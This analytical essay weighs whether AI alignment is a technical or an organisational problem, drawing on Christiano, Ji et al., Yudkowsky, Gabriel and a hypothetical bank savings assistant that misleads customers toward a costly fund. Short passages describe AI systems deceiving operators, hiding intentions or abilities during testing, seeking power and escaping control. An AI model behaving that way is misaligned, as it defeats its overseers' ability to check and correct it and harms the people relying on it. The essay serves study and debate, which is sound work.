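# Is AI Alignment a Technical Problem or an Organisational and Management Problem?

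## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals, or respect the values, that people intend for it. Many researchers hold the technical framing, which treats alignment as an engineering task concerned with the properties of the AI system and the methods that produce and test them. Others hold the organisational framing, in which alignment also includes the incentives, governance and management of the organisations that build and use AI. Governance here means the rules, decision rights and oversight that bind an organisation, whether they come from inside it (e.g. a board) or outside it (e.g. a regulator).

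Part of the disagreement is about whose wishes count. In the narrow sense, called intent alignment, a system is aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. Social alignment is a more demanding standard, which requires the system's effects to be acceptable to everyone affected. A system can meet the first standard and fail the second. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, while feeding addiction or polarisation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further, contending that aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economic system with them.

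Three academic fields supply most of the arguments. Computer science studies how to build, train and test computing systems. Philosophy includes the study of what such a system should aim at and whose values should count when people disagree. Information systems research, based mostly in business schools, studies how organisations adopt and manage computer technology. It often treats that technology as a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, routines and institutions that determine its effects.

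If alignment is an engineering task, organisations should hire machine-learning researchers to do it, and investigators should examine the model after a failure. If it is also a management task, auditors, lawyers and organisational researchers have a claim on the work and the funding, and investigators should also examine how the company approved the release, including the minutes of the meeting. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, argues that the emphasis on technical alignment suits AI companies because it directs fear at the AI and away from the firms that gain power by building it. He would prioritise government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness. A commenter under the essay objected that technical and institutional work don't compete, and compared technical alignment to the equipment of high-security biology laboratories.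 In the commenter's view, someone has to invent that equipment and someone else has to get laboratories to use it, and the invention is worthwhile even if some laboratories are careless.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that waiting for a solution to alignment may delay measures that societies already need, and wants anyone who deploys AI agents to remain identifiable and accountable for the agents' effects. The meaning of alignment is also ambiguous in law. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but Jha and colleagues point out that the Act's treatment of audits does not separate the different meanings of alignment, so officials have no clear basis for saying what an alignment audit should examine.

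### From training to release

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Its developer is the organisation that trains it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, divides development into six often overlapping stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product.

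Developers first gather material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful content. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a dependable assistant. By this point, people have made consequential choices about what to leave out of the data and how much to spend.

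Post-training turns the base model into a product a company can sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called raters judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, engages workers through data platforms to judge answers and to try to provoke bad behaviour from the models. Someone at the developer chooses the raters and their instructions.

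Developers also write down how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document. Anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from various departments approve the final version. The document ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users by authority, to set which ones the model should follow when they conflict.

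Anthropic's counterpart is a "constitution", a set of written principles. Fortune (2026) reports that during training, the model critiques and revises its own answers against these principles. An earlier account, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, describes a second phase in which an AI system, rather than human raters, uses the principles to pick the less harmful answer. Anthropic says Claude now also uses the constitution to write training material and rank possible responses.

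Commercial judgement also enters here. The constitution acknowledges that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or the company's reputation. OpenAI commits in its document to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. *The problem with the word alignment* disputes that managers can choose the goals separately from the engineers who train the model to pursue them, because a given training method may instil some goals easily and others hardly at all. If so, the choices of goal and method constrain each other.

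Developers test models during training. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic evaluated snapshots of the model from several points in training, mostly in-house, and also used outside testers' findings when deciding to launch. The developer has to decide how to respond to test results. After seeing how capable Claude Mythos Preview was, Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it generally. With Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, tests found some deterioration in responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) in its own chat product, and left the fix in training to later models.

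Most people then use the model through a product, often one built by another organisation. An adopting organisation is a firm or public body that uses someone else's model. It writes its own system prompt, connects its own data, and decides what the assistant may do and which employee checks the results. Fixing a problem takes time or computing power, or makes the model less useful. The alignment tax is the extra resources a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make a system aligned. Competition makes this tax harder to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

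### Principals, agents and hidden information

Economists' vocabulary for delegation suits this process well. The principal delegates a task, and the agent carries it out. A homeowner who hires an electrician is a principal. The electrician may prefer to finish early, and the homeowner cannot see the wiring behind the plaster. This gap between what the agent knows or does and what the principal can observe is called an information asymmetry. It matters most when the two parties want different things, because the agent can then serve its own interests without the principal noticing.

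An AI product involves several principal-agent relationships at once. A customer relies on a company, the company relies on its managers and on the developer, and the model acts for all of them. In Anthropic's constitution, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and the users. Claude should give weight to the interests of third parties, but they are not principals, so it does not take their instructions.

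Some of what principals cannot see is hidden from everyone, because even developers poorly understand how their models work internally. Much of the rest is known only to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, though it adds that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets. Publishing the rules does not close this gap. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training and leaves the sources of the company's further guidelines unclear. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes this kind of opacity to incentives and institutional arrangements as well as technical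 limits. It draws an organisational conclusion, treating governance as the main medium of alignment rather than a constraint added afterwards.

### A bank's advice assistant

A hypothetical bank licenses a language model and uses it to build an assistant that advises customers on their savings. A customer has €20,000 to put away for five years and asks for something cheap and safe. The assistant recommends the bank's own fund, which charges 2 per cent a year, although the bank also sells a fund with the same risk that charges 0.2 per cent. If the investments neither rise nor fall, the advice costs her about €1,700 over the five years.

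Her loss does not show that the assistant is misaligned. Großmann argues that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none, so alignment has to be judged against an intention or some other target fixed in advance. If the expensive fund had doubled in value by luck, the advice would have been no better founded. To judge the assistant, we need to know what the bank, the developer and the customer wanted from it, and how it came to recommend that fund.

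Perhaps the bank's product team wrote a line in the system prompt telling the assistant to prefer the house fund whenever the customer qualifies. If the assistant obeys, intent alignment is working as it should for the bank, but the result is a failure for the customer and by the standard of social alignment. Whether it is a failure for the developer depends on the developer's own rules. If they forbid misleading a user, the assistant breaks them by obeying the bank. Someone who holds the technical framing can say that the model works and the bank is cheating its customers, which is a matter for the financial regulator. On the organisational framing, the bank's sales incentive is itself part of the alignment failure.

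The bank could get a similar result without telling the assistant what to recommend. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant in which only the choice of questions changes, and the component that makes the final recommendation receives no information about sponsorship. The platform asks about a feature on which the favoured product excels. The user answers truthfully and the recommendation fits her answers, but she can still end up with a worse product because the platform never asked about the feature she cares about most. The test is synthetic, so it shows how this can happen but doesn't estimate how much real shoppers lose. The bank's assistant might similarly ask about online access and brand, but never about fees.

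In the opposite case, the bank sincerely instructs the assistant, through the system prompt, to recommend the cheapest suitable product, but the assistant still favours the 2 per cent fund. The model picked up this habit in post-training, by generalising from raters' preference for confident answers about well-known premium products. Neither the bank, the developer nor the customer wanted this, and both framings count it as an alignment failure.

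Developers know the problem well. OpenAI says that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its written rules, and that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the rules 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of that improvement is an artefact, because the rules changed after GPT-4o was trained. Management still plays some part here, because somebody decided to use general raters for financial questions rather than more expensive specialists.

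In the last version, the assistant has the same habit, but the bank knows about it. Before launch, a tester runs 1,000 sample conversations and finds that the assistant recommends the expensive fund in 120 cases where the cheap one fits better. The developer can retrain the model in three months, but a manager at the bank releases the assistant on schedule.

The assistant now behaves as it would have if nobody had tested it. Under the technical framing, the misalignment is therefore unchanged, and the manager's decision is a separate failure of risk management. Under the organisational framing, the decision is part of the alignment failure, and may be the worst part. The customer has lost out under both framings. It is harder to say whether the assistant has failed the bank, because the bank's policy forbids the recommendation but the manager, who acts for the bank, has accepted it. The manager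 is also an agent, whose bonus may depend on the launch date and whose directors may never see the test results. "What the operator wants" has no obvious meaning when the operator is an organisation whose members want different things.

Releasing an assistant with a known flaw is also not always wrong. The bank's human advisers may have pushed the expensive fund more often than the assistant does, or the manager may have added a filter that catches most of the bad recommendations. Anthropic took a similar interim step when it changed a system prompt while working on a fix in training.

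### Scope, cause and remedy

Two people who argue about the bank may be arguing about different questions. The scope question is what the word "alignment" should cover, the cause question is what produced the failure, and the remedy question is who can prevent it. Experiments, company records and case reports can help answer the cause and remedy questions, but they cannot settle the scope question, because that depends on what people need the word for.

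What counts as alignment is a separate question from what causes failures. Someone can count the bank's incentives as part of alignment and still find that they had nothing to do with a habit that came from the raters. A researcher may also believe that bad management causes most failures and still reserve the word "alignment" for the engineering task, just as someone can blame most road accidents on drivers without treating recklessness as a property of the car.

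Knowing the cause is not enough to identify the remedy either. When the bank orders the recommendation, the cause is a management decision, but people outside management may be able to undo its effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user-typed counter-prompt of thirty tokens (short chunks of text) removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve language models tested. This remedy works only for customers who know to use it, and the paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, which it identifies as the case that matters for policy. When post-training produced the habit, the bank cannot retrain the model, but it can test the assistant and refuse to launch it.

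It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and infer the scope of alignment research from the best remedy. A law against hidden sales incentives might protect the customer better than any change to the model, but that would not make legislation a branch of alignment research. Jha and colleagues caution against this mistake when they ask researchers not to treat policy distinctions as distinctions of scientific scope. Someone can also define alignment as purely technical without believing that engineers can make AI safe by themselves. The commenter who disagreed with Casper works on technical alignment, considers it indispensable, and says that practically every researcher in the field he can think of also talks about governance and competitive pressure.

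## How computer science draws the boundary of alignment

The people who first wrote about aligning AI were thinking of machines far more capable than humans. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the goal "friendly AI", meaning advanced AI whose aims are good for humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of the "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used Bostrom's term until other people objected. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) describes the control problem as how to cope with an AI that may want something different from its operator, for example by locking it inside a very secure computer. Alignment is one approach to this problem, in which developers avoid the difference in wants altogether.

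The change of name from "the control problem" to "alignment" drew attention away from organisations. The control problem can include staff and procedures, because somebody has to build the secure computer, guard it and decide who may use it. Alignment, in Christiano's sense, is only about what the machine is trying to do.

MIRI gave an early definition in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) introduced the paper that December as a technical agenda. All six of the paper's research topics concern the design of an agent, which in this literature means a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether or not anyone has delegated a task to it. Four of the topics are about reliability: how an agent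 should model a world that it is part of, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason when it lacks the time to work out every logical consequence, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. The other two are how to make a design tolerate human error and how a system could learn what to value.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that extensive testing is not enough for a very powerful system, and that developers also need a formal understanding of why the system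 should work.

They did consider human error, but as something the design must tolerate. In their agenda, they ask how to build an agent that will help its programmers correct it, given that the first version will inevitably contain mistakes. The agenda does not cover how a company might organise its work so that programmers make fewer mistakes.

The phrase "AI alignment" dates from about 2016, according to Jha and colleagues. That year, Taylor and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to advanced machine-learning systems and proposed eight research areas, some about specifying the right objective and some about limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. The intended beneficiary was also changing. The 2014 agenda referred to human interests, but Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, described his subject as aligning AI with "operators'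 goals". He was introducing a talk and may not have meant this as a considered definition, but Christiano made the operator central a year later.

### Alignment as a property of the system

Christiano defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is the standard source for what the previous section called intent alignment. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to give H what H wanted. An aligned assistant may also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

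Christiano therefore leaves out much that other researchers include. He treats working out what people really want as a separate problem, along with working out what is right, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel would class as part of the normative component of alignment. Christiano excludes such problems because he thinks many of them are much less urgent than getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and because he expects them to need totally different techniques.

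Of Christiano's reasons, only the point about techniques clearly applies to companies, which he was not writing about. A developer cannot change what a model is trying to do by giving the board new voting rules, or relieve the pressure to release early by collecting more judgements from raters. His point about urgency is much weaker here, because anyone who believes that competition between developers will lead one of them to release a dangerous system has reason to think the competition at least as urgent as the research. The technical framing often starts from Christiano's definition, but his argument for it does not show that organisational problems can wait.

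Christiano also calls his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive. We can't simply infer the motive from the training objective, because evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people do not generally try to have as many children as possible. Christiano finds "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying". The difficulty is worse still if H is a bank whose manager and directors want different things. He considers a broader definition defensible and has no strong view on whether the word "alignment" should refer to his problem, but he insists that the problem needs its own name.

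### Governance inside the field

A developer can train a model with great care and still not know whether the training has worked. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji et al., 2023; fourth version, February 2024) organises the field around this difficulty, dividing alignment work into two phases called forward and backward alignment.

In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet alignment requirements, which state the properties they want and how to measure them. Part of this work is learning from feedback, such as raters' comparisons of answers. Another part is dealing with distribution shift, which occurs when a system faces situations unlike those in its training. For example, a model may learn to win people's approval instead of following their intentions. If both lead to the same behaviour in training, nobody can tell which the model has learned until it is in use.

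Backward alignment means checking whether a system is aligned in practice and keeping it aligned. It includes assurance, which consists of safety tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and research into the model's internal workings. It also includes governance, which Ji and colleagues define as creating and enforcing rules for safe development and deployment. People use what they learn from this work to revise the alignment requirements, which then guide the next round of training. The name is slightly misleading, because backward alignment happens before, during and after training.

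Ji and colleagues include governance because tests cannot capture all the complications of real use. They cover government regulation, developers' own risk assessments, and outside audits. In one scheme they describe, auditors examine the company that provides a model, then the model, and finally the applications that use it. On this view, a company's internal procedures are a proper subject for alignment research.

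Ji and colleagues, however, awkwardly place competition between developers "right on the boundary of alignment", inside the larger field of AI safety. A company's rules for assessing a model would then fall within alignment, while the competitive pressure to break those rules would be a marginal case. Yet they warn that racing gives developers an incentive to neglect safety. They also treat malicious use as a marginal case, since a system that helps a criminal is aligned with its user. They acknowledge that the line between alignment and safety is becoming blurred.

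Although the field includes governance, researchers are still aligning AI systems rather than organisations. Ji and colleagues state that AI systems are their primary focus. Their survey names four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Each is a property of an AI system, and they say that governance by governments, industry and third parties serves all four.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with Christiano. "Alignment" names both a property, which Christiano defines, and the field of work that tries to produce it, which Ji and colleagues describe. Similarly, health is a property of patients, but the health service employs managers and inspectors as well as doctors. Someone could accept Christiano's definition of an aligned system and still think an alignment research institute should study how companies approve releases.

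Another way to include these subjects is to use a broader term than "alignment". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "safety" as its general heading. It groups specification, design and verification under the development of trustworthy systems, and puts the assessment of downstream impacts under risk assessment. Researchers who have a general term have less need to stretch "alignment" to cover everything that might go wrong.

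### Organisation as a separate condition

Some people who define alignment narrowly demand a great deal of organisations. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists what a project would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without causing a catastrophe. AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He wrote the list in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and MIRI published it nearly unedited in May 2022.

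Yudkowsky grades each dimension in steps. The table gives the lowest grade, which he calls "token", and the one he considers adequate.

| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People opposed to the very idea of aligning AGI do not hold power over the project | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff can keep some discoveries secret, at a moderate cost to themselves | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and staff see only what they need to know |
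| Operational security | Random people cannot wander through the building | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly favour dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders have an explicit long-term commitment to humanity's good, and put avoiding its destruction first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI does not automatically do as they wish | A technical lead who can devise new alignment methods has almost unlimited influence |
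| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project has a two-year lead over everyone else |

These demands follow from Yudkowsky's forecast that the leading project would spend at least a year with an AGI it could not yet align well enough for its purpose. During that time, anyone with the code would be able to remove the AGI's safeguards and run it at full power, so a theft or a reckless board vote could be fatal, however good the technical work had been. He therefore wanted a board that would not object if the technical leaders kept a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public.

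Yudkowsky does not present the six dimensions as a definition of alignment. In a 2017 strategy statement, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, MIRI explicitly separated the two. It named two factors that would be responsible for a success: an "operationally adequate" project must have a technological lead, and it must understand in detail how its system solves problems. MIRI added that it knew of no project that met all the organisational conditions.

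The alignment mindset dimension is hard to classify as either technical or organisational because it describes the people in a project but depends on their technical insight. Yudkowsky thought it the hardest of the six to obtain, because leaders who lack this insight cannot tell an expert who has it from someone making empty statements about safety. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it arises before anyone has trained a model. If leaders hired the wrong technical lead as a result, their management failure would cause a technical failure.

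The list is limited as evidence because it is one person's forecast, written five years before ChatGPT and not supported by research on real organisations. Its requirement of secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the outside audits that Ji and colleagues describe, since auditors can't check what is kept from them. A project might admit a few trusted auditors, but the public would then have to accept their findings without seeing the evidence.

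*"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) reaches a similar view by examining a plan that was popular in AI companies. Under the plan, developers use weak AI to help find ways of aligning stronger AI. They keep each generation under control with the techniques found so far, and pause if the next generation would be too dangerous. The article assumes for the sake of argument that the technical steps can work, and considers whether a company would actually pause.

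The author, who had worked as a manager, sees several ways this could go wrong. Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around the procedures. Signs of danger are subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan. A pause leaves staff idle or worried about their jobs, so they may press managers to avoid one. Researchers who disagree can take what they know to a less careful company. Even if the safety team does everything right, the product teams may carry on.

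The essay cites high-reliability organisations, which do complex and dangerous work with very few serious failures, as evidence that organisations can do better. The standard examples are nuclear power stations, airports and nuclear aircraft carriers. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute five principles to them: staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line operations, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person with the most relevant expertise decide, regardless of rank.

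Instead of discussing these individually, the essay borrows the general lesson that written procedures fail unless the people who follow them believe in their purpose. Everyone with power in an AI company, including senior engineers, would have to regard being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. The author adds three management principles from personal experience: an organisation can have only a few top priorities, changing a culture takes prolonged attention, and whoever leads the change needs the chief executive's clear backing.

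The essay's main case is Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa and reported a large fall in serious safety events after eight years of changes to its management and culture. If an AI company needed as long, it would have to start well before its systems became dangerous. But the author acknowledges that the hospital group was reporting on itself and that it was unclear exactly what its measure meant. Hospitals also find out quickly when they have harmed a patient, whereas an AI company may not recognise its failures for some time. A comparison with biological laboratories, where workers reportedly do as little safety work as they can get away with, relies on a conversation with one former employee. The essay makes a good case that a pause would be hard to carry out. Its stronger claim, that a company must put organisational reform among its top three priorities or cause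 a catastrophe, is by the author's own account a personal judgement.

Industrial accidents also figure in the work of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, who sort the possible causes of an AI catastrophe into four categories:

- Malicious use, in which people intentionally cause harm with AI.
- AI race, in which competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.
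- Organisational risks, in which accidents arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that develop it. The precedents include Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.
- Rogue AIs, in which people lose control of systems that pursue flawed objectives, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive their operators.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the problems of rogue AI "more technical" than the other risks and propose further research on control. For organisational risks, they recommend a stronger safety culture, internal and external audits, several layers of defence and better information security.

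The categories describe causes, and a single disaster could have more than one. Hendrycks and colleagues list failing to invest in safety research and suppressing employees' concerns as organisational risks, but a company that does either is also more likely to build a system that escapes its control. An investigator who found a deceptive model would therefore still need to examine the company's safety budget and the warnings it ignored. Separating organisational risks from rogue AI helps people decide what to do about each, but it does not establish how many failures have purely technical causes.

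### Competing uses of the word

Computer scientists disagree about what an aligned system would be like, as well as about how much work belongs to alignment. For each use of the word "alignment", Jha and colleagues ask what is being aligned and to what, and they find three ideals in the literature.

Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, and any shortfall in its performance counts as misalignment. The assistant that bought apples for someone who prefers oranges is therefore misaligned, although it is aligned under Christiano's definition.

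Social judiciousness concerns AI in the setting where people use it. Under this ideal, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. The cause may be biased training data, careless deployment or a powerful organisation that uses the system for bad ends. Of the three ideals, this one is the most compatible with the organisational framing, because it requires aligning more than just the model.

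The focus on avoiding takeover comes from Bostrom and MIRI. On this view, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the main fear is that a highly capable AI will hide its objective until people can no longer interfere.

A measure that serves one ideal can harm another. Training a model to hallucinate less, or present fewer falsehoods as fact, is an improvement by the standard of social judiciousness because the model will spread less misinformation. The same change may concern someone worried about takeover, because a more accurate model may also better understand its own situation, including when it is being tested. A misaligned model could use that understanding to conceal its abilities. Similarly, training a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless improves its visible behaviour, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

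Jha and colleagues argue that the conflict over hallucination exists but do not measure it, and they leave to future research how often such training increases the abilities that would help a model to scheme. They also acknowledge that some measures, such as filtering the training data, can serve several ideals at once. Their claim that no single ideal could unify the three is less convincing. Car designers have to trade low weight against protection in a crash, but "a good car" is still a coherent aim. The conflicts do show that a developer who promises to make a model "more aligned" has not yet said what will improve or what may get worse as a result.

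A more systematic attempt to find out what researchers mean comes from McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They searched the Scopus database for English-language computer science papers up to November 2023, which gave them 734 results. Screening reduced these to 128, and the reference lists of those papers supplied another 44. For the resulting 172 papers, one researcher labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions according to their subject. The team then chose 85 papers for full analysis and grouped the labels into six themes:

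- the motives for value alignment research and the approaches to it
- its challenges
- the nature of values and how they change
- how humans and AI reason with values
- how the two work together
- the design of value-aligned systems

The team found that definitions in the literature were diverse, often shallow and sometimes absent. It defines value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that expresses abstract values and puts them into practice in different contexts. The process has to deal with the cognitive limits of humans and AI, and with conflicting ethical and political demands from different groups. On this definition, a developer cannot complete alignment before release. If values and contexts change, someone has to keep checking the system, and an organisation will usually have to pay that person.

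When McKinlay and colleagues chose the 85 papers, however, they favoured those about implementation and set aside those that focused on AI governance, saying that the subject was relevant but belonged in another analysis. Governance was therefore unlikely to appear among the themes, so the review is not evidence that computer scientists leave it out of alignment. One researcher also did all the labelling, so we do not know how far another reader would have found the same themes.

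OpenAI has used "alignment" to mean task reliability. When its researchers introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, they noted that language models can give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers. "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users," they wrote, as quoted by Jha and colleagues. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution now cover more than user satisfaction, but both still focus on the model's behaviour.

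### What each boundary leaves out

The three positions lead to different verdicts on the bank manager who released the savings assistant after a test had shown that it tended to recommend the expensive fund. On Christiano's definition, the verdict depends on what the assistant was trying to do, and the manager's decision makes no difference. If the assistant was looking for the cheapest suitable fund, as the bank had asked, and got the fees wrong, it was aligned but needed better information. If it was trying to promote premium products, it was misaligned.

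In Ji and colleagues' framework, the manager's decision is a failure within alignment work, because the test is part of assurance and a rule that could have stopped the release would be part of governance. Pressure from rival banks would still be a borderline matter. Under Yudkowsky's approach, the decision would be a failure of command, as important as a flaw in the model but distinct from it.

Yudkowsky, however, was writing about the few projects that might build AGI, and the 2023 essay on bootstrapped alignment is also about AI companies. Neither is much use to a bank that licenses its model from someone else. Ji and colleagues warn briefly that organisations adopting a system may move it into a new field without checking that it works there. Computer scientists have focused far more on developers than on the organisations that use their models.

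The narrow definition leaves out most of what went wrong at the bank. It can also mislead a customer, who may hear that an assistant is "aligned" and assume that it is on her side, when it is aligned with the bank. There is still a good case for the definition, because people need to be able to say that a system did exactly what its operator wanted and that the result was terrible. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the danger comes from the model doing what its user intends. Calling this "misalignment" would put it in the same category as a model that deceives its operator, although the first case calls for controls on who may use the model and what it will agree to do, and the second for a change in what the model is trying to do. Christiano's point about different techniques supports keeping the two apart.

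## Philosophical arguments for a wider or a narrower definition

Christiano's definition leaves open which aims an AI system ought to have. Several philosophers treat that question as part of alignment, and some also include the institutions that answer it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into the technical problem of how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative problem of which ones to encode.

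Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers could first learn how to give a machine any values they liked and somebody else could choose the values afterwards. His argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Some moral theories have a similar structure. Act utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so a programmer could at least try to write it as a reward. Rights are harder to express this way. A right not to be tortured holds even if torture would do more good than harm in total, and Gabriel suspects that developers will find it difficult to guarantee respect for rights in a system that learns by maximising. The engineers' choice of method could therefore rule out some values before anyone had discussed them.

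Part of Gabriel's argument is dated. He wrote that some moral theories require an agent to understand reasons, which was beyond most systems of the time, but developers now write principles in ordinary language and train models to apply them. The two components still affect each other. A rater who sees one answer at a time can reward politeness more easily than fairness towards people who never appear in the conversation. Gabriel concludes only that methods may influence which values developers can encode. He keeps the simple thesis as a goal because he wants the technology to be compatible with a wide range of moral outlooks.

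Engineers still face the normative question if they have the system learn values from people, because they must decide whose behaviour it should learn from and whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists. In Gabriel's view, a record of what people do or believe cannot establish what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken.

"What people want" is also ambiguous. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment and finds a difficulty with each.

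| Target | What the system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally tells it | In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests she prefers | Behaviour may reflect addiction, and people who have had little may learn to want little |
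| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A well-informed person may still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Stealing may be in her interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | People disagree about values, and someone has to choose between them |

Christiano's definition is closest to the second row. Gabriel prefers the last row, because moral principles can combine the other targets, for instance by letting people direct an AI as they wish unless doing so would harm someone else. This raises the standard, but the standard still applies to the system. Organisations become involved when someone has to choose the principles.

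### A fair way of choosing

Gabriel wants a way of choosing principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than expecting philosophers to identify the true moral theory and hand it to engineers. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) defends this approach on political grounds, arguing that unless people agree on principles collectively, some will impose their views on others.

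One possible way to choose principles for AI systems is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Someone who does not know whether a rule will help or hurt her has to judge it on general grounds. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* adds that the public can examine a principle more easily than a large dataset of choices in particular cases.

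In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) explain what the principles would have to settle. They think that alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours itself over the user or society, the user over society, the developer over the user or society, or society over the user. It is also misaligned if it harms the user or society and benefits nobody. They do not count an assistant as misaligned if it favours the user over the developer. For example, an assistant with strong privacy protections may be aligned even if those protections leave the developer without a sustainable business.

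The savings assistant that recommends the bank's expensive fund is almost a case of favouring the developer over the user, except that the bank did not train the model. Gabriel and Keeling describe developers as those who give an assistant its goals and constraints. The bank could fit that description, but then the company that trained the model would have no separate role. They were writing about personal assistants, and their scheme would need a fifth party to cover an adopting organisation.

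The word "disproportionately" also needs explaining. An assistant has to favour somebody whenever interests conflict, and only a principle can determine how much is too much. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. They reject human intentions and the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" as targets because neither gives an AI enough guidance when it deals with many parties in many settings, and neither explains why the people it affects should accept what it does. *Helpful, harmless, honest* also finds tensions between the formula's three goals.

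Taken literally, this account makes the origin of the principles part of alignment. Suppose that two developers train identical models on identical principles, but one obtained the principles from a fair public deliberation and the other wrote them at a board meeting. Only the first model would be aligned, although nobody could tell the two apart by examining them. This seems odd if alignment is a property of the system. A comparison with law makes it seem less odd, since a statute passed by a parliament has an authority that the same words would lack if a usurper had decreed them. But whether a statute has authority is a different question from whether people obey it. People can likewise ask whether a model follows its principles, and whether its developer had any right to choose them, without using the word "alignment" for both.

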